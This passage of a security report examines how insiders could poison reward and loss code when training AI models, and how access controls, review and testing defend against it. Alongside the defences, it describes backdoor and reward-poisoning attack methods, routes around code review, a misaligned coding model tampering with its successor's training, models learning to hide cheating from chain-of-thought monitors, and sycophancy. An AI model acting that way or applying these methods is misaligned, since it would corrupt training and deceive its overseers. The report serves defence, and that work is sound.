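The delivery robot in the corridor shows how far apart these thresholds can be. With γ at 0.9, setting off for the door is worth 8.1 and for the dock 2, a gap of 6.1. By the general formulas, an attacker who wants the robot to choose the dock must fail if Δ is below about 0.3 and can succeed if it is above about 5.8. The formulas are reliable but don't settle what happens between those values. This case is small enough to solve exactly. Lowering each of the three rewards on the way to the door by Δ, and raising the reward for the dock by Δ, narrows the gap by (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 1)Δ = 3.71Δ,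 so the actual threshold is about 1.64.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues found the same looseness in a chain of five states. The learner received a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at one end. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it was in the state at the other end. Δ₁ and Δ₂ were both 0.0069 and Δ₃ was 0.132, but attacks worked when Δ was 0.1.

The chain also shows how an attacker benefits from watching the learner. A non-adaptive attack changes rewards based only on the state and action, so it has to wait until the learner happens to reach the states that matter. In the worst case, that wait grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attack reads the learner's current table, temporarily makes the route to those states look attractive, and then teaches the unwanted behaviour once the learner arrives. The time this takes grows much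 more slowly if the attacker cares about only a few states.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the learner's table didn't yet produce the target policy. Over 1,000 trials, a non-adaptive attack with Δ at 0.2 averaged 9,430 such steps, and an adaptive one with Δ at 1 averaged about 30. The best adaptive attack they found took 13. The adaptive attacker was allowed changes five times as large, so adapting explains only part of the difference. When Δ was 0.1 for both, adapting gave no benefit. In a fairer comparison, with Δ at 2 for both and chains of three to twelve states, the number of steps rose exponentially with chain length for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive ones.

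As a defence, Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action scores far higher than the others. This helps when the attacker's changes have a fixed maximum size. It helps much less against an insider who edits a weight, because multiplying every score by ten widens the gaps but also makes the effect of the edit ten times larger.

### Experiments on simulated robots and games

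Tables are impractical when there are too many states to list, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. The theorems above mostly don't cover neural networks, so the evidence comes from experiments.

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's rules. The attacker chooses a target policy and penalises the learner according to how far each action is from the one the target policy would take. The main experiments used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Xu and Singh trained the car for 240,000 steps and the robot for 600,000, using a different learning algorithm for each. They repeated every condition 10 times, with targets that included random, mediocre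 and expert policies.

When the penalty was large enough, the learner's actions came close to the target's for all three kinds of policy. When it was very small, they sometimes stayed about as far from the target's as with no attack, which is consistent with a threshold. A larger penalty did not always increase the total tampering, because the learner gave up the penalised actions sooner.

Xu and Singh also capped the total amount of tampering, with penalties of up to 3 per step in MountainCar and 50 in HalfCheetah. These are large changes, given that every step in standard MountainCar earns −1. After the attacker reached the cap, the learner mostly continued to follow the target policy, provided the cap was not too low. It rarely tried other actions, so it rarely received the untampered rewards that would have corrected it. A team that finds and removes a tampered reward halfway through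 a run therefore can't assume that further training will repair the policy.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) present an attack that plants a backdoor, making the policy take one chosen action whenever the trigger appears in its observations. Earlier attacks gave a fixed bonus for that action and a fixed penalty for any other. They prove that this can fail however large the bonus is, because later rewards may outweigh it or the learner may change its ordinary behaviour to collect the bonus more often. SleeperNets instead sets the size of each reward change after the episode, or attempt, is complete, based on how it turned out.

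The experiments covered six simulated environments: two Atari games, two driving tasks, a robot navigation task and bitcoin trading. In each, the triggered policy took the chosen action 100% of the time, averaged over three training runs. One earlier attack, restricted to similar access, ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%, and another ranged from 0.2% to 99.3%. Without the trigger, the policies earned at least 96.5% of what an unpoisoned policy earned. That minimum comes from the navigation task, where the standard deviation was 25.4 percentage points, so the true figure is quite uncertain after only three runs. Because the attacker stopped interfering whenever the backdoor was fully working, the share of altered observations fell to 0.001% in one Atari game and 0.0006% in the trading task.

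The main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the altered rewards can become large enough to show up as outliers. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed that earlier backdoor attacks fail once rewards have to stay within their natural range. They built an attack that obeys this limit and still succeeds 100% of the time in several environments, because it also alters the observations and actions in the training records. Clipping is therefore a useful obstacle to an attacker who can change only rewards, but a much weaker one to an attacker who can edit all the training records. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes existing SleeperNets-type attacks as often ineffective or easily exposed. That assessment may be biased, since the paper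 proposes a replacement, but it is a reason not to treat the 100% figure as universal.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor by making the smallest possible changes to rewards alone. Their attacker solves a version of the optimisation problem above in which the target policy acts normally in ordinary states and badly in those containing the trigger. They tested the attack on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D, with five repeats of each experiment.

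In Hopper, the poisoned policy lost 2.18% of its normal return without the trigger and 82.31% with it. In Walker2D, the losses were 4.59% and 71.27%. The abstract highlights these figures, but they come from different settings of the margin ε: 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. Without the trigger, the Walker2D policy lost 25.57% of its return at 0.5, which routine testing would probably reveal, and the Hopper policy lost 22.64% at 0.01. Zhang, Lu and colleagues could compare six settings and report the best. An insider with one chance at an expensive training run would have to guess the best setting, so the chance of staying hidden is probably lower than in the results the abstract highlights.

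In a separate CartPole test, the attack also required less total change to the rewards than three simpler methods (1.58 on the paper's measure, against 1.75 to 3.97). It made small changes in many ordinary states, while the simpler methods made large changes in triggered states, so a scan for outliers would find fewer of the attack's changes.

The attackers in these studies need quite different knowledge and access:

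| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues, adaptive version | The environment's rules, the learning algorithm and the learner's current table | Each reward, as it arrives |
| Xu and Singh | The possible states and actions, and what the learner does at each step | Each reward, as it arrives |
| Rathbun, Amato and Oprea | The states, actions and rewards of each completed episode | Rewards and observations before the policy update; later, what the finished system observes |
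| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | The stored training records, and a normally trained policy to imitate | Stored rewards; later, what the finished system observes |

The attackers in two of these rows have more access than "black-box" suggests. Xu and Singh's attacker can't see the learning algorithm but can rewrite every reward on its way to the learner. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also call their method black-box, but their attacker first trains a normal policy, which requires a copy of the environment or something close to it. All four attackers sit between the environment and the learner. An engineer with access to the running job, or an intruder with the engineer's credentials, could take that position, but an annotator could not. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea therefore recommend isolated training systems.

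An insider who edits the reward function has some advantages over these simulated attackers. The insider usually knows the environment and the algorithm, and the training job applies the edit to every attempt automatically. But the edit has to pass or bypass review. A reward function receives only the inputs the pipeline gives it, so it normally can't insert a trigger into the observations or read the learner's progress. Reward code that tried to do either would deserve a reviewer's attention.

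### How far the results carry to language models

Simulation is probably the smaller obstacle. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, even though the attacker could manipulate only part of what the robot observed. The differences between language models and all these robots affect the theory more deeply.

A robot's action affects which states it reaches next, and much of the attacker's effort in the chain example went into steering the learner to the right state. A language model usually gets its tasks from a fixed set and one reward at the end of each answer. An attacker doesn't need to steer it, so the large benefit of adapting the attack to the learner may mostly disappear. Exploration is harder for a language model, however. The guarantees for Q-learning assume that the learner tries every action in every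 state repeatedly, which is realistic for five states and two actions. A language model can produce more answers than any training run could sample, so training may never sample the answer that a changed reward favours.

The experiments' budgets are also hard to apply to a pipeline that normalises rewards, because they limit the size of an attack's changes, and size is then a poor guide to their effect. A style score with a weight of 0.01 can determine an update, as the earlier example showed, while adding 50 to the reward of every attempt at a task would have no effect. A team should therefore measure a suspected change after normalisation.

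Most direct evidence on language models concerns the data the reward is applied to. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted harmful behaviour that a trigger activates in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by adding about 200 poisoned training tasks, without modifying the grader. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task, as essentially robust to poisoned preference data when a rule supplies the reward. The two findings are compatible because a pipeline with a rule-based reward has no human preferences to poison, but its training tasks can still be poisoned.

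*Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes a mechanism with no close counterpart in the control tasks. GRPO uses a single number to raise or lower the probability of every token in an answer, so if a high-scoring answer also contains something unrelated and harmful, training reinforces that too. The paper studies training in which untrusted computers contribute answers, but the mechanism applies more widely. A planted bonus would reinforce whatever else the favoured answers tend to contain, so it could change the policy's behaviour well beyond the feature it rewards.

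*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) comes closest to testing a bad grader directly. Its grader was faulty by mistake rather than through tampering, which makes no difference to what the policy learns. When a language model was trained with GRPO on 320 sampled answers, the grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of all answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats moved in the same direction. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen an almost perfect run. The speed of this change depends partly on the starting point, since more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training began.

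## Controlling who can change the reward and loss

Logged scores may not reveal a faulty reward, so preventing unauthorised changes before training starts is better than relying on noticing them afterwards. The main way to prevent them is access control, which determines who can read or alter each part of the reward and loss. The methods come from ordinary software security, but they are harder to apply here because researchers constantly change rewards for good reasons, and people soon find ways round a control that treats every change as suspicious.

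### Least privilege

A team usually begins by removing permissions until each person and program has only the access its work requires, which is the principle of least privilege. Booth and colleagues recommend this for training pipelines (PO.5.1.R3), and ask organisations to minimise direct access to models and "model elements", wherever they store or run them (PS.1.1.R2). In their notation, R marks what an organisation should do and C what it should consider.

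Applying the principle to a reward inventory removes a good deal of access. For example, a researcher who designs graders needs to read the loss code but rarely needs to edit it.

Booth and colleagues also recommend that organisations permit only indirect access to model weights (PS.1.1.R4), and suggest that they consider preventing all human access to them (PS.1.1.C1). These restrictions suit a reward model, because nobody can judge it by reading its weights. Researchers can send an answer to a scoring service and receive a score, and only the job that trains the reward model needs to write the weights file. Reviewers have to read grader code before they can approve it, so the team has to let several people read it and restrict who can write to it instead.

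### Separate storage

Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from AI models and data (PS.1.1.R3). They give no reason, but one is that a training job needs write access to the place where the policy's weights are stored, because it regularly saves checkpoints there. If the reward model is stored in the same place under the same permissions, any code in the job, including a compromised library, can overwrite it. Storing the reward model with the preference data creates a similar problem, because someone with permission to correct a record could also replace the model.

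Keeping files in separate folders doesn't isolate them if the same credential opens both folders. The reward model needs its own permissions that let the training job read the file but not write to it. The same reasoning applies to grader code and hidden tests, although PS.1.1.R3 doesn't mention them.

### Separate roles and a second approver

Somebody must still be able to edit the grader. The usual solution is to divide the work so that whoever writes a change can't approve it, and whoever approves it can't deploy it.

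Multi-party authorisation requires the consent of two or more people. Booth and colleagues list it in PS.1.3.R4, alongside encryption and digital signatures, as an additional protection for model weights. A reward model consists of weights, so the item covers it on a natural reading. The item doesn't cover grader or loss code, and it doesn't clearly cover β or the weights that combine rewards, although the task it belongs to also protects "configuration parameter data". Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation when anyone modifies a dataset, updates a data-filtering algorithm or deploys a model. A grader does much the same job as a filter, so their recommendation is the better precedent for reward code.

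An approval should apply to one exact version of the code, so that any later edit cancels it. Otherwise an author can get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. The system should also choose the reviewer, because authors who choose their own can pick whoever reads least carefully. The setting that requires review needs at least as much protection as the code it governs.

An engineer who asks an AI coding agent to write a change may be able to approve that change if the agent submits it from its own account. The records then show two parties although only one person was involved, so the team should count an agent's change as its operator's. A second agent should not be the only approver either. Booth and colleagues suggest checking that no AI model makes significant security decisions without a human in the loop (PW.1.1.C2). Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model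 used for coding could try to tamper with its successor's training.

How much it helps to have a second person review changes to the reward depends mostly on how carefully that person reads them. Suppose twelve people can each change the reward alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing this power in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 1.2%. If an attack instead needed two willing conspirators, and each person's willingness were independent of the others', the chance would be about 66 × 0.001², or one in 15,000, since twelve people form 66 pairs. But an insider who can fool the reviewer doesn't need a conspirator. If reviewers miss half of all disguised flaws, the yearly chance falls only from 1.2% to about 0.6%, so what the reviewer tests matters a great deal.

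### Credentials that expire

People keep their access to a system for as long as their password or key works. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a case in Beijing. In July and August 2024, a company told one of its departments three times to move its files to a new cluster of servers, and said the department would then lose its right to use the old one. On 3 September, 29 days after the last notice, an engineer from that department logged in to the old cluster with his old password, which still worked, and used administrator rights to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after 89 terabytes had been deleted, including training material and models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

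The company made two mistakes that could also occur in a reward pipeline. It announced the end of the department's access but did not disable the accounts, and it let an engineer in one department hold administrator rights over another department's files. The old password would not have worked if credentials had expired after a working day unless renewed, and if renewal had included a check that the holder still needed access.

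For reward code, a researcher might receive write access for eight hours at a time, and a training job might receive a key that expires when the run ends. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. The LiteLLM attacker's key had been public since May and still worked in October. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously searching development environments for plaintext secrets (PO.5.1.R6), which would catch some keys that people leave in files. Expiry does not stop an insider who is authorized to renew their access.

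### Emergency access

A grader will eventually crash at night while its only approver is asleep, so the team needs an emergency procedure. Without one, someone will keep a spare administrator password, which becomes the easiest way past every other control. It is better to give the person on call temporary extra permission through a system that alerts colleagues at once, requires a reason, records every command and withdraws the permission after an hour or two. The system must store the log where the person on call can't edit it, and someone else must read it the next day.

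For rewards, the emergency permission should normally allow a person to pause a run but not to change how it computes rewards. A pause wastes some computing time, but a bad reward used for six hours can affect the policy even after the reward is corrected, as in Xu and Singh's simulations. If the person on call must edit a grader, the team can save a checkpoint first and return to it if the reviewer later rejects the edit.

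### A permission matrix for a small team

In an example team of six, Ines and Omar are researchers, Paul and Lena maintain the training code, Ruth leads the research, and Dana administers the computing platform. On this team, deploying a change means adding an approved version to the list from which training jobs load their components. Nobody may approve their own proposal.

| | Grader | Reward weight | Loss code |
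|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Omar, researchers | Read, propose, approve | Read, propose, approve | Read |
| Paul and Lena, training engineers | Read | Read | Read, propose, approve |
| Ruth, research lead | Read, approve | Read, approve | Read, approve |
| Dana, platform administrator | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

Ruth can approve changes in every column so that work doesn't stop when someone is on holiday, but she can't propose any. Paul and Lena can read the grader to add scrutiny, but they never edit it. The hidden tests can stay in separate storage that fewer people can open. Dana needs only a version number to deploy a change, so her row doesn't include read access. Whoever runs the storage can usually read its contents, so Dana's cell describes the team's policy, not a technical barrier.

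The reward weight has the same protection as the grader because changing one digit can reverse the policy's preference, as it did with the two answers about medicines.

### Tracing one change

Suppose Ines finds that the policy is too hesitant about routine questions and wants to lower the safety weight from 1 to 0.8. She proposes the edit and writes down her reason. The system assigns Omar to review the change. He reads it, looks at the test results and approves that version. Dana adds it to the list of approved versions. Ines then starts a run using the new version, and the job loads the weight from it. Three people handled the change, but only Omar judged it, so Ines could get a harmful weight through by deceiving him alone.

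If the launch command accepts a safety weight, she can enter 0.4 when she starts the run, without deceiving anyone or changing the approved 0.8 in the repository. This is the shortest way around the controls because it takes one person and one step. The matrix doesn't show this route because it has no column for launching a run.

The program that starts training jobs should let the person running it change only a short list of settings, such as the random seed, the number of machines and how often to save a checkpoint. Everything that affects the reward or loss, including β, γ, the clipping limits and the addresses of grader services, should come from the approved version. A list of forbidden settings would be weaker, because someone would have to remember to update it whenever an engineer added a setting.

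Researchers will probably ask for a permitted range instead of a fixed value, and even a modest range can matter. With the safety weight at 1, the more careful of the two answers about medicines has a probability of 88% when β is 0.2 and more than 99.9% when β is 0.05. Approving that range means approving both policies, so a reviewer should first calculate what happens at each end.

Ines could also start a modified copy of the training program that ignores the list, so the platform has to refuse to run unapproved code on the machines that train important models. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations consider confining all model development to approved environments (PS.1.1.C2).

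Dana can take the next shortest path alone, in four steps: switch off the review rule, merge an edit, deploy it and switch the rule back on. The team can require Lena's consent for any change to the rules, send the logs to a service that Dana doesn't administer, and have each job compare a hash, or digital fingerprint, of what it loaded with that of the approved version. An attack through the platform then requires either two people or much more skill on Dana's part.

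It helps to repeat this exercise for every column and write down the smallest number of people who could get a change into a run without anyone else reading it. For many small teams that number is one, at least at first, and they learn more from it than from counting their controls.

### The ByteDance case

In a disciplinary notice of 5 November 2024, ByteDance accused a former intern of sabotaging a research project's training jobs that June and July by writing and altering code. The company said he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. 智东西's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, recounts the notice and identifies him as Tian Keyu, who had been an intern at the company for three years.

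ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reported that he repeatedly denied involvement at the time, and that legal experts thought the claim roughly matched the direct losses, including wasted computing power.

Posts on Chinese social media alleged losses of tens of millions of dollars and the involvement of 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, but ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated". Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reported that the company also denied any effect on its commercial projects or its large models. That denial is hard to reconcile with a later Reuters article, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, which gives the alleged target as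 the company's infrastructure for training large language models.

The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages the company had claimed, and to forfeit all his wages. These details come from 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg article by journalists who had seen the ruling. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong but called it a vigilante act.

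His account is narrower than the company's, and the two accounts call for different controls. If he altered shared training code, requiring a second approver might have stopped him, as long as the jobs ran only approved code. If he only shut down a colleague's program, he didn't need access to the code, just permission to stop other people's jobs, which least privilege should have denied him. None of these reports mentions a change to a reward function, but the case shows that a grievance about resources can be enough to make a trusted insider interfere with training.

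It also suggests that the consequences may not deter everyone. In the year ByteDance dismissed Tian, a paper on which he was first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By October 2026 his new company had raised nearly $30 million. The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes went to prison, but the reported judgment against Tian was for breach of contract. Someone who quietly altered a reward would leave less obvious damage than either did, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat such a change.

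### The change to Grok's prompt

According to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, somebody circumvented its code review process for prompts on 14 May 2025 and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI's public statement did not name the person responsible.

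xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock. The review requirement matters most for protecting rewards, but employees can skip a review unless the system rejects unreviewed files.

A judge prompt, like a system prompt, is a page of plain English that one person can change in a minute, but an attack through a judge prompt would be harder to notice and to undo. When Grok's system prompt was changed, users saw the odd answers within hours, and restoring the old text removed the instruction. A changed judge prompt doesn't affect users until training has built its preferences into the model's weights, and restoring the text doesn't remove them. Publishing a judge prompt would also help people game it, but showing it to every researcher in the company would bring some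 of the benefit of publishing it.

### What developers say they do

Developers' public accounts of insider controls deal mostly with model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of the stronger safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, lists two-party authorisation for access to weights, enhanced change management, limits on which programs can run on employees' machines, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Change management could well include reward code, though the term is general. The limits on outgoing data help against theft, but someone can edit a reward without taking any data out.

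Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which accompanied version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, sets a more directly relevant goal. The company aims to keep central records of its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. These records should include changes to rewards. They would help detect tampering but would not block it, and setting the goal does not show that a working system exists.

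*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes OpenAI's controls in more technical detail, though the account is now more than two years old. OpenAI required approval from several parties to access sensitive resources, such as stored weights, and to merge code into the branch from which it deployed its infrastructure. Access grants could expire after a set time. Reward code needs the same kind of merge rule, but the description concerns infrastructure, so it doesn't establish that graders or loss code had this protection.

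The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security levels on the risk that someone will steal a model's weights. A company could meet a strict standard of this kind and still let any researcher set a reward weight when launching a training run.

Outsiders can tell little from these documents about whether one employee could change what a model learns to do. Developers may already protect their reward code through ordinary code review, and they have good reasons not to publish the details. But they could briefly state how many people must approve a change to the reward used for a released model. Outsiders would learn much more from this, and it would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

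### The cost to research speed

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. If the six-person team tries 40 reward settings a week and each review takes 15 minutes, colleagues spend ten hours a week on approvals. The team may well lose more time waiting, because a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to plan the next sits idle until someone is free to review it.

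Most of these runs produce models that nobody will use. The team can therefore let researchers change rewards freely in experiments and require approval only for runs whose weights it might release or use to train another model. If two of the 40 runs need approval, reviews take half an hour a week. Booth and colleagues allow for this arrangement, since they list cost and feasibility among the factors an organisation should weigh and suggest that it consider human approval for security checks above "risk-based thresholds" (PO.4.1.C1). The threshold should depend on how the model might be used, not on the size of the edit.

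These controls are weakest when an experiment with an unapproved reward turns out unexpectedly well, because somebody will want to release its weights and save the cost of another run. Repeating the run with an approved reward is safer. If that is too expensive, a reviewer should examine every setting of the original run before anyone promotes the weights. The reviewer should expect some pressure to approve them, since the company has already spent the money.

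Secrecy within the team also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of data filters among separate groups so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, but they warn that this slows the work, may produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who can see everything. For rewards, the last drawback seems serious enough to reject the approach. Except for the hidden tests, it is easier and safer to let many people read the reward and loss code but few change it.

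### Executives who can override the controls

Every approval path in the matrix depends on Omar being free to refuse. His approval means less if Ruth wants the change and also decides his pay, and a chief executive has the same influence over everyone in the table. Banerjee and Aarne think that executives face weaker institutional constraints than other insiders, and cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars contained software that detected an emissions test and behaved differently on the road. Requiring several people to approve a change offers little protection when the organisation itself wants the result.

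Executives can do their jobs without permission to propose, approve or deploy changes to the reward. Once those permissions are removed, an executive who wants a secret change has to ask someone else to make it. For models that many people will use, one approver can come from outside the executive's chain of command, for example from a security group that reports to the board. An automatic notice can go to the same group when someone switches off a review rule. These measures don't bind a founder who also controls the board, and in that case only someone outside the company could provide a real check.

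An executive may also have a legitimate reason to change a reward, such as wanting the company's assistant to be more cautious about medical questions. The controls should let that change through quickly and record who decided on it and why. An executive who wants a model to favour their own interests has much more to fear from such a record, particularly if dozens of researchers can read the changed code.

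## Testing reward and loss code before it is used

When Omar approves a new safety weight, he is predicting what a policy will learn from it, and he can make an honest mistake. Most software with a serious fault eventually crashes or returns something plainly wrong. Training on a faulty reward usually finishes without an error message, because the algorithm maximizes whatever reward the code computes, even if it is wrong.

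The loss also tends to look normal. If someone swaps the preferred and rejected answers in every record used to train a reward model, the loss falls just as it would have without the swap, because a network with reversed scores fits the swapped records exactly as well as the intended network fits the correct ones. In policy-gradient training, the loss rises and falls for reasons largely unrelated to the policy's quality, so engineers mostly watch the average reward, which the code under review computes.

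Reward code also often has no known correct output. A tester can check a date-sorting function against a list sorted by hand, but nobody can look up whether the tone of a reply should score 0.62 or 0.71. Omar can confirm that the code matches Ines's description of it, but that doesn't show what a policy will do to earn the score.

Loss code is easier to test in principle, because it implements a known formula, but developers haven't always checked that it computes the right value. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) examined three popular open-source libraries for training neural networks and found that the tests checked only the shape of the loss (for instance, that the code returned a single number) and not its value. They add that results on GPUs are hard to test because they vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system. The survey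 is several years old and doesn't focus on reinforcement learning, so current training frameworks may have better tests.

### Accidents in reward code at OpenAI

An error in reward code affects a policy in the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate, so accidents are evidence of what a malicious edit could do. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers trained a 774-million-parameter language model to write text that human labellers liked, such as cheerful continuations of a story. A refactoring (a rewrite meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged) accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. According to the researchers, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing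 else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

The formula for the reward with its penalty shows why two reversals did more harm than one. The intended quantity is

r − β log(π/π₀)

If a bug reverses all of it, the second term rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the text falls apart. Reversing the penalty once more restores that term and leaves

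−r − β log(π/π₀)

Training then pushes the policy toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to fluent English. In the medicines example, with both weights at 1 and β at 0.1, this change would cut the best policy's share of careful answers from 98% to 2%.

The accident shows that a fault of a character or two can last for an entire run when nobody is watching. It doesn't show that a subtle edit would escape notice, because anyone who had read a few samples would have stopped that run. The researchers suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. Labellers in this project often rated the model's output while training continued, so they could have seen the problem first.

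The project also produced a fault that no test of the code could have found, because the reward code worked as intended. OpenAI had only asked the people who compared summaries to ensure accuracy, but they preferred sentences copied from the original, so the models learned to copy. One model that summarised news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released in ChatGPT in April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

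OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on stored test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But the A/B tests measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn those ratings, so a good result was only weak evidence that the reward was sound. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

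Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The company later said that releasing it had been the wrong decision, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was qualitative.

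OpenAI had tested the adjustments individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Individual tests can miss a problem that appears only in combination. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new reward signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. Adding either signal alone leaves the accurate answer ahead by 0.08, but adding both puts it behind by 0.04. An insider could likewise split a harmful change into two proposals, each of which a different reviewer would reasonably approve.

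In another accident at OpenAI, graders had access to text that should have been hidden from them. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers search it for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader also scores the reasoning, a model may learn to cheat without writing down its intention to do so. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that, in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, language models used as graders had access to the chains of thought of the models being trained.

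Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, assessed the evidence that the exposure had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Discussions with OpenAI's staff substantially informed the review, so it is better treated as a knowledgeable second opinion than as a separate measurement. This kind of fault can occur even when every score is calculated correctly, because the pipeline only has to pass one extra field to the grader.

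OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that they recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

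OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that, during training and before deployment, it evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These evaluations could detect the damage from an exposure, but preventing an exposure requires checking what each grader receives.

### A backdoor planted through the loss

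Loss code can give an attacker more freedom than a reward, which only strengthens behaviour that the policy already shows. Loss code works directly with the model and its inputs, so it can also train the model on other material, including a demonstration of something the model has never done.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built an attack of this kind. Their attacker can change only the code that computes the loss. The attacker knows the task, the general type of data and the possible model designs, but has no access to the training data, the running job or the finished model. An outside contributor to an open-source library would be in roughly the same position. An engineer at the company would know more, so the experiments probably understate what an insider could do.

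The malicious code computes the ordinary loss, then makes altered inputs that contain a trigger and computes a second loss for the behaviour the attacker wants. The model trains on the weighted sum

L = α₀L_main + α₁L_backdoor

If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model does worse at its main task and someone may notice. The right balance depends on the data and the model, so this attacker can't set it in advance. The code therefore calculates the weights during training, using a standard method for learning several tasks at once. It first finds the gradient of each loss, which is the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise that loss fastest. It then chooses weights that are not negative and add up to 1, so as to minimise

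‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖²

where g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the main and backdoor losses. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with g₀ twice as long as g₁. The quantity to minimise is then proportional to 4α₀² + α₁², which gives α₀ = 0.2 and α₁ = 0.8. With these weights, a small update lowers both losses by the same amount, so neither task crowds out the other.

The experiments compared models trained with and without the malicious code:

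| Main task | Planted behaviour | Main-task accuracy without and with the attack | Backdoor success without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Label any image with a small pattern as a hen | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Do the same for a single altered pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Do the same for a real object in the scene | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
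| Counting faces in photographs | Identify four chosen people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
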